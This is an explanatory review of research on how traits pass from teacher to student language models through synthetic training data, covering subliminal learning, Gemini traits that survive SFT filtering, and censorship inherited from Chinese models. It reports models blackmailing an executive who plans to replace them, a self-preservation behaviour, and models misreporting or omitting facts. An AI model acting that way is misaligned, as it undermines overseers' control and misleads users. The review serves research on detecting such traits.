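Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it does not acquire that trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found data that did not change a student under the usual training but still contained enough information to identify the teacher's trait. Some of the students acquired the trait when the researchers trained a different set of weights.

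The finding that these traits depend on the system prompt still holds. A trait that appears only under one prompt is less likely to affect users, but harder for testers to find.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on whether teacher and student must share a starting point for traits to transfer. They varied the starting weights, the order and content of the pretraining data, and the models' size and design. They found some transfer in every combination, so no single one of these has to be shared for transfer to occur.

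However, the transfer was usually much weaker. Among students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control, the median rise in the probability of the teacher's animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model. It was 6.0 points when the models shared starting weights but differed in the order of their pretraining data, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the data order differed. Between Pythia and OLMo, it was 2.5 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

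When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, the advantage of sharing a model with the teacher largely disappeared. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation after pretraining. But a textbook corpus contains only the words the generator chose, so the results for number sequences are the closer comparison.

Ordinary prose may carry traits between models better than numbers do. Hu et al. and Tang et al. both cite studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text on many subjects. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a possible reason. If different models represent texts in similar ways, each example may be weakly associated with the teacher's trait in all of them, and thousands of these associations can add up.

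It is much harder to show that the transfer is subliminal when the data is prose, though. A filter can guarantee that a list of numbers contains no remarks about owls, but a filtered essay by a model that prefers owls may still show some enthusiasm for birds, night-time or woodland, and a student model from any model family could learn from that.

### How much this matters for synthetic textbooks

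The strongest form of the effect should not arise for most published textbook corpora. Mixtral generated Cosmopedia, for example, and a model pretrained on it from scratch starts from random weights. That model initially lacks almost everything Mixtral knows, so any one of Mixtral's traits is a tiny share of what training moves it towards. Olmo 3 also trained on reasoning traces from Gemini and QwQ, which have different base models from its own.

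Two models are more likely to share a base when both come from the same company. A developer may use lessons written by its current model to train the next version from the same base. Someone who downloads an open base model may fine-tune it on lessons written by its chat version. Either could do this without intending harm. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the non-profit FAR.AI who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

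The risk also depends on when in training the student sees the data. Tang and colleagues used versions of the Pythia models from different points in pretraining as students. Early versions acquired little from number sequences, even when the teacher was a late version that could pass its preference on to other students. A teacher's data may therefore transmit little in this way at the very start of pretraining. By mid-training, where developers put much of their synthetic data, the student is better able to acquire the trait.

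Mixing in other data weakens the effect, as Hu and colleagues found when they combined a teacher's numbers with unrelated ones. We would expect this from the two-weight model, since other examples pull the student in other directions. Dilution varies greatly between real models, from Olmo 3, where synthetic text was a small share of the base model's overall training, to phi-1.5, which trained on hardly any ordinary prose. The amount of data is unlikely to be the limiting factor, since Cosmopedia has 30 million samples, thirty times as many as Feng's largest dataset.

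The traits in these experiments were also unusually simple and strong. A typical instruction told the teacher that it thought about cats all the time. Developers don't give a textbook generator a comparable instruction, such as to be obsessed with deference. An ordinary generator's influence may even be beneficial. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that fine-tuning a Llama model on text from an ordinary teacher lowered its measured social bias by 3.4 to 7.9 points, although a separate control with creative writing showed almost no change.

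Testing the generator first would help, but it would not fully predict how much of a trait its data will pass on. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how the documents that taught them the preference were written. Two generators that both score as mildly deferential might therefore pass on different amounts of deference.

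A deferential generator will probably write lessons that show deference openly, as in Maya's apology, and a student with any base model can learn from that. The visible content is therefore more urgent to check when another company's model wrote the lessons. If the generator and the student share a base model, removing every apology gives less assurance. The developer would also need to train a second copy of the student on lessons from a generator without the habit, filtered the same way, and see whether the two students treat experts differently.

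## Gemini traits that survived data filtering

Removing every answer that shows a teacher model's unwanted habit often fails to keep the habit out of a student trained on the remaining answers. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team published an informal report on why this happens, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* It covers three traits of Google's Gemini models. Unlike the preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues deliberately gave their teacher, these traits were not introduced for an experiment, so the case is closer to what happens in commercial training.

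The team concentrated on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because of the results in an earlier post. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, with versions that had received only pretraining and Gemini's SFT. The two kinds of model scored similarly on tests of harmful requests, dilemmas about how an AI should act, and cheating at programming tasks. This means that most such behaviour in Gemini must come from pretraining or SFT. The team did not extend the finding to other companies' models, and one reader suggested that Gemini's later safety training may simply be weak.

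### The three traits

| Trait | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Tell the model again and again that its answer is wrong | Average intensity of negative emotion, from 0 to 10 |
| Date doubt | Use 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026 | Share of responses that doubt it is really 2026 |
| Blackmail | Give the model a chance to blackmail someone in a fictional company | Share of runs in which it does |

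A model judge does the scoring in all three tests.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) devised the distress test in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer, for up to eight turns. On their scale, an ordinary apology scores 1 or 2 and an incoherent breakdown scores 9 or 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7 for apologising for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". The largest model they tested from Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored 5 or more in over 70 per cent of eight-turn conversations. Every model from outside Google did so in less than 1 per cent. "Distress" describes what a model writes, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to the feeling.

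The blackmail test is a modified version of one from Anthropic. In it, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The DeepMind team calls the scenario highly contrived.

Date doubt is closer to a mistaken belief than to a value, but it is useful here because it is easy to recognise. A filter should have little trouble finding a remark that the year cannot really be 2026, whether it appears in the answer or in the written reasoning.

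### Seven explanations

The team listed seven reasons why a trait might survive when developers delete the examples that display it.

1. Some of the remaining examples show the trait too faintly for the filter to catch, and the student generalises from those to the obvious form.
2. The trait passes through data with no visible connection to it, by subliminal learning.
3. The model picked up an idea of what Gemini is like during pretraining, and once the SFT data identifies it as Gemini, it behaves accordingly.
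4. The remaining answers still look like the work of an assistant that has the trait, and the student becomes that kind of assistant, as the persona account would predict.
5. The SFT prompts never cover the relevant situation, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. Certain prompts make a model generalise oddly however well the teacher answers them, as training on nothing but trick questions might.
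7. Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that any SFT data would produce an assistant with it.

The remedy depends on the explanation. A more sensitive filter would help remove examples that show a trait only faintly, but it would not affect a trait the model had already acquired in pretraining.

### Changing the teacher and keeping the prompts

To narrow the list, the team compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, whose finished model does not show the three traits. The main experiment had four steps.

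1. The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo 3's SFT data.
2. It assembled four sets of answers to them. One was the set in Olmo's own training data, which QwQ and another Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two more Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the other three.
3. It fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately, which produced four students.
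4. It tested every student for the three traits.

The students had the same starting weights and prompts, so any large difference between them had to come from the answers they were trained on. If all four had doubted the date, the cause would have been pretraining, or a gap in the prompts that pretraining filled. If none had, including the student taught by Gemini, the likely cause would have been Gemini's own SFT prompts, which none of the students had seen.

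Deleting examples separates these possibilities less well than swapping answers does. Suppose that any 2,000 of Gemini's answers are enough to teach a trait. Deleting 500 out of 10,000 would change nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that those 500 played no part in teaching it. Deleting nearly everything would remove the trait, but the student would learn from so few examples that it might pick up new oddities. With a swap, the investigator can replace any number of answers without changing the prompts.

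Swapping answers also has a stronger effect than removing them, because the model learns something new instead of keeping whatever it had already learned. This makes the result harder to interpret. If a trait disappears after a swap, the old answers may have caused it, or the new ones may have suppressed a trait that came from somewhere else.

### Which traits followed the teacher

Date doubt and blackmail depended on which model wrote the training answers. Both persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not in the one trained on Olmo's. The results for Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern, so the difference was not peculiar to Olmo's data. The experiment rules out the idea that pretraining had fixed these two traits so firmly that SFT could not change them. It is also more direct evidence that the data caused the traits than most of the evidence on deployed models,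 because the same base model turned out differently when trained on different answers to the same prompts.

A model that overlooks the chance to blackmail someone will look well behaved, so the blackmail result needed a further check. The finished Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity in its reasoning, so it may have avoided blackmail only because of limited ability. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini models. But when it did notice, it was the least likely of them to blackmail, so training on those answers had changed its behavior as well.

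The students resembled their teachers only loosely. Teachers that doubted the date more tended to have students that doubted it more, but the students always doubted it less than their teachers did. The students scored higher than their teachers on blackmail, so testing only the teachers would have underestimated the problem.

Distress behaved differently. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT data to the Olmo prompts, by about the same amount whichever model had written the answers. Something specific to Gemini's prompts may cause the distress, or Gemini's data may contain frustrated answers that only those prompts elicit. The team did not investigate these explanations, but it also suggests that the Olmo prompts may include too few situations like the test for a student model to learn from any teacher how to handle repeated criticism.

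Pretraining seemed to matter for distress as well, because a Gemini base model expressed more of it than an Olmo base model when both were trained on Olmo's data. Soligo and colleagues had found the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo fairly similar, with later training raising distress in Gemma and lowering it in the other two. The two results do not directly conflict, because Soligo and colleagues studied Gemma rather than Gemini and tested base models by having them continue passages that another model had begun.

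### Replacing answers and deleting them

The team next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers in one training set to find out which of Gemini's answers mattered. When the team chose Gemini's answers at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with their share of the data. Blackmail followed a more erratic pattern and appeared with fewer of Gemini's answers.

The team then guessed at five subsets that might be responsible. A model judge sorted the prompts by Gemini's and Olmo's replies, so a prompt counts as date-related below if either reply mentions a date.

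| What either model's answer does | Prompts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 210 |
| Refuses a request from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset | 89 |
| Plays a role | 540 |
| Mentions a date | 734 |
| Mentions that it might be in a simulation | 2,327 |

Two of these guesses turned out well. The outcome was the same for date doubt with the 734 date prompts and for blackmail with the 540 role-play prompts.

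| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all the other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, because the team deleted the prompts | Gemini's | Present, with almost no change |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows, where the student learned from the same 9,266 Gemini answers that the judge had not connected with dates. The student doubted the date when trained on those answers alone, but not when the team added 734 answers from Olmo's data. The team reports seeing something similar when it filtered distress out of Gemini's own SFT data, and describes neighbouring behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap.

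If that is right, the trait comes partly from the null curriculum, as sycophancy may have done in Wei and colleagues' models. When a student model has no example of how to treat a date in 2026, its response to one depends on everything else it has learned, which in this case came from a teacher model that treats such dates as doubtful.

The result also suggests that deleting every Maya story in which a patient apologises for asking a question might leave the finished model as deferential as before. Keeping the prompts and having a different author write the answers may work better, because the student model would then train on stories of patients questioning doctors without embarrassment. No one has tried this with lessons for pretraining, where the much larger volume of other text could dilute the effect of the rewritten lessons.

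The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles and treats the test as one more part to act. On this view, the student inherits the role-playing, which leads it to blackmail too. A filter that looks for blackmail would not remove a harmless answer in the voice of a pirate. Developers would first have to work out that role-playing and blackmail are connected, and the team made that connection partly by guesswork.

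Some of the other results fit this explanation poorly. Almost every subset the team tried affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts increased it, although those prompts make up less than 1 per cent of the data. If so many kinds of answer can teach blackmail, it is odd that replacing only the role-play answers would remove it. The subsets may overlap, since people often use role-play to try to get round a model's safety rules, or the blackmail scores may be too noisy for fine distinctions. The explanation of date doubt is better supported, because no other subset affected that trait more than the team expected.

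### Is this subliminal learning?

The DeepMind team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning, mainly because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The differences between the teachers' and students' scores also seemed to the team too irregular for the students to be simply absorbing whatever traits their teachers have.

Subliminal learning is less likely when the teacher and student start from different weights, but it is still possible, since Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models than within one. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports noisier transfer between model families, but the effect specific to the teacher's trait remained when the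 teacher was compared with a matched one that lacked the trait. Two Gemini models may behave more alike than models from different companies, which could make transfer between them easier.

The date experiment provides a better argument. When the team replaced the 7 per cent of Gemini's answers that mention dates, date doubt disappeared. If the signal were spread evenly through the answers whatever their subject, replacing any 7 per cent of them should have lowered date doubt by only about that fraction.

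However, this argument doesn't explain why deleting the same prompts failed. Something in the other 9,266 answers was enough to produce date doubt, and the team has not identified it. Two of the seven explanations fit best. The answers may contain faint traces of the trait, such as a habit of questioning the premises of a request, which no judge would flag as doubt about the year. Or they may together convey a recognisable character who would also doubt the date. The team considers the smooth rise in date doubt as Gemini's share grew to be mild evidence for the second explanation, but many faint traces would also produce a smooth rise.

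Distress did not rise and fall with the other two traits. This seems to weaken the idea that the student behaves like Gemini because it has learned that it is Gemini, since one general sense of being Gemini should have changed all three traits together.

The experiment also doesn't show where Gemini 3.1 Pro got its doubt about the date. The team suggests that a behaviour one model acquires in another way, such as reinforcement learning, may then pass easily to later models through SFT. If so, a developer could remove the original cause and still find the trait in the next model, because the previous model wrote some of its training data.

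### The same effect in open models

Outsiders cannot repeat this work on Gemini, whose weights and SFT data are private. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the study of Olmo's values, ran similar experiments with models that anyone can download. These experiments are only partly independent because Conmy belongs to the same DeepMind team, though he ran them while unaffiliated.

In the blackmail experiment, the teacher model was Gemma 4, which blackmails in nearly every run of Anthropic's scenario. Conmy trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma 4's answers to 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo data.

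| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No answers from Gemma | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by a Qwen model | 8.7% |

The 844 role-play prompts were about 4 per cent of the total. Deleting them made no difference, but replacing their answers removed most of the increase, much as in the DeepMind experiment. That left a blackmail rate of 8.7 per cent, well above the Qwen model's own 2 per cent. A small Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers hardly ever blackmailed anyone, so the trait did not spread to every student.

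Distress did pass from Gemma 3 to that kind of Qwen model, even after a filter removed every answer that scored 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion. A stricter filter discarded 1,988 of the 20,000 answers, about twice as many, but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63. These scores are low on a ten-point scale, and the student was much calmer than its teacher, but it still scored higher than a student trained on a Llama model's answers. The choice of teacher made little difference to distress in the DeepMind experiment, possibly because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a less extreme teacher than Gemma 3.

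Conmy also tested whether the student was distressed because it identified as Gemma. Removing every answer that contained a name such as "Google" or "Gemma" stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but the student remained just as distressed. In a further experiment, a Llama model inherited Chinese censorship from a Qwen teacher even after filtering.

### When removing or adding examples does work

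Soligo and colleagues had run into much the same problem with Gemma. They collected 650 calm answers by reassuring Gemma in the prompt and keeping only answers that scored 0 or 1 for distress, then fine-tuned Gemma on these and some ordinary instruction data. This did not make it calmer. The calm answers were in effect filtered data from a teacher model prone to expressing distress, so the DeepMind findings give some reason to expect this failure.

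Preference optimisation on only 280 pairs cut the share of responses scoring 5 or more for frustration from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Each pair contained a calm answer and a frustrated one to the same kind of unsolvable puzzle, but the improvement extended to questions unrelated to puzzles. Bhatia and colleagues' value gap may explain why the method worked, since the two answers in each pair differed in exactly the trait the researchers wanted to change.

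Deleting data can also work. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 during preference optimisation. It ranked the preference pairs by how strongly they seemed to encourage the behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour, as did reversing their labels. Rosser and Lee, whose filters had little effect on Olmo's general habits, used filtering to completely remove emergent misalignment from a model when half of its training data was reckless financial advice. Filtering seems to work best when the harmful examples form a distinct block that a judge can recognise, and worst when a trait is part of the teacher's general manner.

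### How far to trust the results

Most of the evidence that filtering fails in SFT comes from a small group of researchers. Josh Engels, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, also supervised Rosser and Lee's study and worked with Conmy on Olmo's values. The findings agree, but the studies share methods and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be.

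They also rely on model judges, both to choose the subsets and to score the traits. Soligo and colleagues checked their judge by having a second model score 260 responses, and 78 per cent of its scores came within one point of the first judge's. This suggests that the two models apply the scale in similar ways, but it doesn't show that people would. A judge that misses faint signs of a trait could also make filtering look less promising than it is.

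Date doubt is hard for outsiders to study. A reader of Google DeepMind's report found in a quick test that Gemma models doubted the date hardly more than a Qwen model did, and asked the team to publish the 800 prompts. Conmy showed 64 documents from 2026 to eleven Gemma and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and none of them doubted the date. The trait may appear only with particular documents or wordings. Blackmail is easier to elicit, but the test is so artificial that a high score may reflect how a model treats fiction more than what it would do with a real company's email.

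The DeepMind results are preliminary and concern one student model. The team tested five guesses and drew its main conclusions from the two that worked best, so repeating the experiments with new prompts would be more useful than analysing the same 10,000 prompts again. Because the team used Olmo's prompts throughout, the experiments show what Gemini's answers can pass on, but not which part of Google's own data gave the released models their traits. Finding that out would require Google to keep Gemini's SFT prompts and replace their answers, which the team says it wants to try. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the report under a programme that works with the Gemini teams to get its results into production, so the people who could run that experiment could also use its results.

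## Whether students of censored models learn the censorship

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misreport certain political subjects, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This censorship is a good test of whether a student model can learn such behavior from its teacher, because it is easy to elicit, nobody added it for an experiment, and a teacher has little reason to show it when answering questions about finance or mathematics.

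The Chinese developer intends the censorship. *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026) relays a 2024 Axios report that the Chinese authorities require companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions to check that answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. An American company that trains a finance model on DeepSeek's answers does not intend to censor it, so if its model also avoided discussing Tiananmen, the value would be unintended.

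### Refusals, falsehoods and omissions

Censored models refuse some questions and distort their answers to others. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a *PNAS Nexus* study that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the time and the Western ones at most 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less, and they disputed the premise of the question, left out key facts or invented them. These problems are harder for a user to notice than a refusal.

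Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) score these behaviours separately in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, then kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of those for the final test. For each question, they compiled a list of true facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects. A model judge first decides whether an answer is a refusal and, if it isn't, marks each listed fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted.

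Suppose an answer is checked against a list of ten facts. If it mentions three, contradicts two and skips five, its lie rate is 20 per cent. An evasive answer that skips all ten has a lie rate of zero, although the reader learns less from it. An investigator who reports only lies will therefore miss omissions, and one who reports only refusals will miss both lies and omissions.

A model may also omit a fact because it never learned it. Casademunt and colleagues could rule this out for many facts, because the Qwen3 models sometimes answered correctly when asked the same question again. Over ten attempts, one model's answers included 26 per cent of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, they included 73 per cent. The examples could not have taught the model those facts, so it must already have learned them.

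### Matched questions

A model that won't discuss Tiananmen may be cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) checks for this by comparing how often models comply with requests involving benign claims and requests involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the benign requests and 18 per cent of those critical of China, the largest drop among 19 models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claim was critical of China (83 per cent against 70), so its refusals reflect general caution.

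Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, paired individual questions, matching Tiananmen with Gwangju in South Korea, labour transfers in Xinjiang with Uzbek cotton, and Taiwan with Kosovo. DeepSeek V4 Flash's answer about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward blamed bad weather and mismanagement, gave no death toll and praised the government's later commitment to food security. Its answer about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, named Stalin, forced collectivisation and three to five million dead. The first answer is slanted but not a refusal, and the second shows that the model can discuss a famine caused by a state.

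The matched gap is the censorship score for the sensitive question minus the score for its neutral twin. No two historical events match perfectly, so even an uncensored model may have a small gap. To measure inheritance, an investigator can compare the student with the same model before training:

share inherited = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

The result is 0 if the student has learned none of the teacher's censorship and 1 if it has learned all of it.

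### What DeepSeek's finance lessons passed on

In July 2026, Yu and colleagues at the San Francisco company CTGT reported training GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on DeepSeek V4 Flash's outputs to improve its financial reasoning. They then asked both models 152 pairs of questions. Half the pairs were political, and half concerned politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan. The team ran its own copy of DeepSeek because companies that host the model sometimes add filters. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the team averaged their scores.

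These are the results for the 76 political pairs.

| Model | Sensitive questions | Neutral questions | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The share inherited is −1.82/45.02, or about −0.04. The student was slightly less censored than the untouched model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02, the untouched model's 3.94 and the DeepSeek-taught student's 2.58. These averages imply that the untouched model, which had no Chinese teacher, had a gap of about 7 points on the economic pairs, so those pairs are less well matched than the political ones.

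The judges seem reliable. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, reports a correlation of 0.948 between the judges' scores and 96 human scores.

The training was very light, though. According to the post, CTGT let the model attempt a problem, inserted a hint where its reasoning went wrong, and trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens of corrected working. CTGT used 176 examples built on the model's own attempts and 181 completions for supervised fine-tuning, none with China-sensitive content, according to a passage from its write-up quoted in the replies. At 100 tokens each, the 176 corrections total fewer than 18,000 tokens.

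GPT-OSS also improved just as much at finance when it learned from its own corrected working as when it learned from DeepSeek's text. DeepSeek's text therefore taught the model little about finance that it could not have worked out with a hint, and the model may have picked up very little of DeepSeek's manner on any subject.

CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT sells distilled models, although those it ships to customers do not use Chinese models. Banks and other regulated firms have hesitated to use models derived from Chinese ones because they fear inherited censorship. But CTGT released its questions, scoring rubric, code and data, so others can rerun the test with different judges or students.

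### The reports of August 2026

On 13 August, two weeks after CTGT published its study, Staunstrup reported in the Swedish business publication Realtid that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit that model's censorship. The claim links to Albergotti's article about the CTGT study, which found the opposite. Albergotti describes inherited censorship as the theory CTGT was testing, and Staunstrup appears to have mistaken the theory for the result. Staunstrup's article adds that the censorship did not always transfer fully, but it cites no other distillation experiment.

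Osmonbekov (2026) described a different study the same day in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Researchers writing in *Nature* further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The trained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. After training on 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

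That is good evidence that state media in a corpus can slant a model. However, the training text was openly slanted news that no teacher model wrote, so the study does not show whether a student model can learn to avoid censored topics from a teacher's answers about other subjects.

### A Llama model taught by Qwen

Conmy's experiment does suggest that students inherit censorship. It was part of the same series of open-model tests as the transfer of blackmail and distress. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and the student was a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters. Conmy trained the student on Qwen's answers to 20,000 of the Olmo prompts, then tested it on Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions.

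A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as China-sensitive. A student trained on the rest still denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts, compared with about 1 per cent for Llama without this training.

| | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | GPT-OSS-120B, already an assistant | Llama with 3 billion parameters, pretrained only |
| Training data | A few hundred finance examples | About 20,000 answers on general subjects |
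| Measure | Matched gap on 76 pairs | Share of facts denied on 90 questions |
| Base, teacher, student | 0.43, 45.45, −1.39 | About 1%, 44%, 35% |
| Share inherited | None | About 0.8 |

The shares are only roughly comparable because the two tests measure different things. Conmy's main figure counts denials, so it shows that a student learned to say false things but doesn't show whether it also learned to keep quiet. His test also has no neutral twins. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to answer confidently might contradict the record on Gwangju too, which would be a general loss of accuracy rather than learned censorship. The untrained Llama is a weak comparison because it had not yet learned to answer questions like an assistant.

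Conmy also added 660 questions about China to the training data. The student's lie rate rose to 48 per cent when Qwen wrote the answers and fell to about 5 per cent when an honest Gemma model wrote them. Deleting examples had not worked, but supplying better answers did, as with the Gemini traits.

### What could reconcile the results

The clearest difference is the subject of the training data. Several readers of Gorlla's post thought that finance problems obviously would not transmit political censorship. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives this view some support. A Llama model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers acquired a substantial animal preference only when the answers covered everyday requests as well as mathematics. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content may transmit the censorship. If answers about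 China were removed, a student could still learn how its teacher treats governments from an answer about press freedom in Turkey.

Conmy's student also saw more than fifty times as many examples. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* studies the number of examples, counting only those generated separately, not repeated passes over a small set. A few hundred corrections may be too few to pass on any trait that they do not display.

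A shared base model cannot explain the difference, because neither student shared one with its teacher. Gorlla gives the different starting weights as a reason to expect no transfer, but Qwen and Llama have different starting weights too. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next. It will need to test the student's base model for censorship first, since Conmy found that the Qwen3.5-9B base already showed a good deal of it before distillation.

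The student's earlier training may matter more. GPT-OSS had already learned how to answer questions about Tiananmen, and training on finance didn't require those answers to change. The Llama base model was still learning from Qwen how to behave as an assistant. Casademunt and colleagues noticed that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 told falsehoods much less often than R1 itself, and suggest this may be because the Llama model was uncensored to begin with.

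But earlier training as an assistant does not always protect a model. Nvidia's Nemotron had that training and still became more willing to blackmail after learning from Gemma. Casademunt and colleagues also found that their Qwen3 models became more truthful after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but less honest after fine-tuning on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions. Only the answers differed, so something in DeepSeek's ordinary chat replies made the models less honest. But those students were already censored, and DeepSeek's replies may have strengthened a dishonesty that they could not have created in an uncensored model.

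Whether students inherit censorship could also depend on its form. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but they picked up broader behaviour associated with benchmark tests, even from number sequences. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen is a similarly narrow habit, whereas defending official positions may be part of how a model writes about any government. A student might then repeat the official line without ever refusing, and counting refusals would miss the inheritance.

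### An experiment to decide between them

It makes sense to start from Conmy's result, because there is an effect that can disappear, and to change one thing at a time.

1. Replace the 20,000 general answers with 20,000 finance answers from the same Qwen teacher. If the denials disappear, the subject of the data was responsible.
2. Keep the general answers but use only 350 of them. This tests the amount of data.
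3. Keep all the general answers but start from a Llama that is already an assistant. This tests the student's earlier training.

Each student should be compared with an otherwise identical one trained on an uncensored model's answers to the same questions, to show how much of the lying comes from being small and newly trained. *Imprinting* (2026) is a good example to follow. It compares students taught by harm-accepting, harm-avoiding and unmodified teachers on STEM questions. It keeps only questions that every teacher answered correctly, so differences between the students cannot come from one teacher getting more questions right.

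All the student models should take both tests, with neutral counterparts added to the 90 questions and separate scores for refusals, denials and omissions. The most useful addition would be GPT-OSS-120B trained on 20,000 general answers from DeepSeek, none of them about China. If it still described the Great Leap Forward as openly as it did before training, CTGT's reassuring result would apply well beyond finance. Until someone runs that experiment, the result supports only narrow distillation into a model that already answers these questions freely.

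### American teachers

American models also refuse some political requests. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's DeepSeek for material criticising political leaders. On average they refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Asked five times for a protest flyer about each leader, Claude Sonnet 4 always refused for Xi Jinping and Thailand's king but always complied for Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

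A student of Claude Sonnet 4 might therefore learn to protect the Thai king. Such students may be common. The NSA, CISA and the FBI allege in a joint advisory of September 2026 that six Chinese developers have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024.

Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat experiment comes close to testing an American teacher. In it, a Llama model became more neutral on immigration after training on an OpenAI chatbot's replies. But some of those replies were about the contested topics, so the student could have copied the reticence directly.

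*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* looks for a less visible route from teacher to student, though it measures what the student calls itself, not what it leaves out. An OLMo model with 32 billion parameters identified itself as GPT in 70.5 per cent of cases after tuning on GPT-4o's answers, and in 45.5 per cent after tuning on answers written by people. The comparison was necessary because the model often claimed to be GPT even without GPT-4o as its teacher.

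The same design would also work for testing whether a student model learns its teacher's refusals and omissions. A researcher could train one copy of a base model on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to questions unrelated to politics and another on human answers to the same questions, then ask both copies for flyers about the king of Thailand and the king of the United Kingdom.

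## How to detect unintended values in a training set

In most of these cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for. They trained a model on insecure code and tested it for malice, or trained a student model on a censored teacher's outputs and asked it about Tiananmen. A developer with ten million new lessons doesn't know what to look for and cannot test for everything. A practical audit therefore starts with steps that take little effort and narrow down what the more demanding ones have to cover.

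1. Write down what the data should teach.
2. Measure the text against human writing of the same kind.
3. Predict side effects before training on the data.
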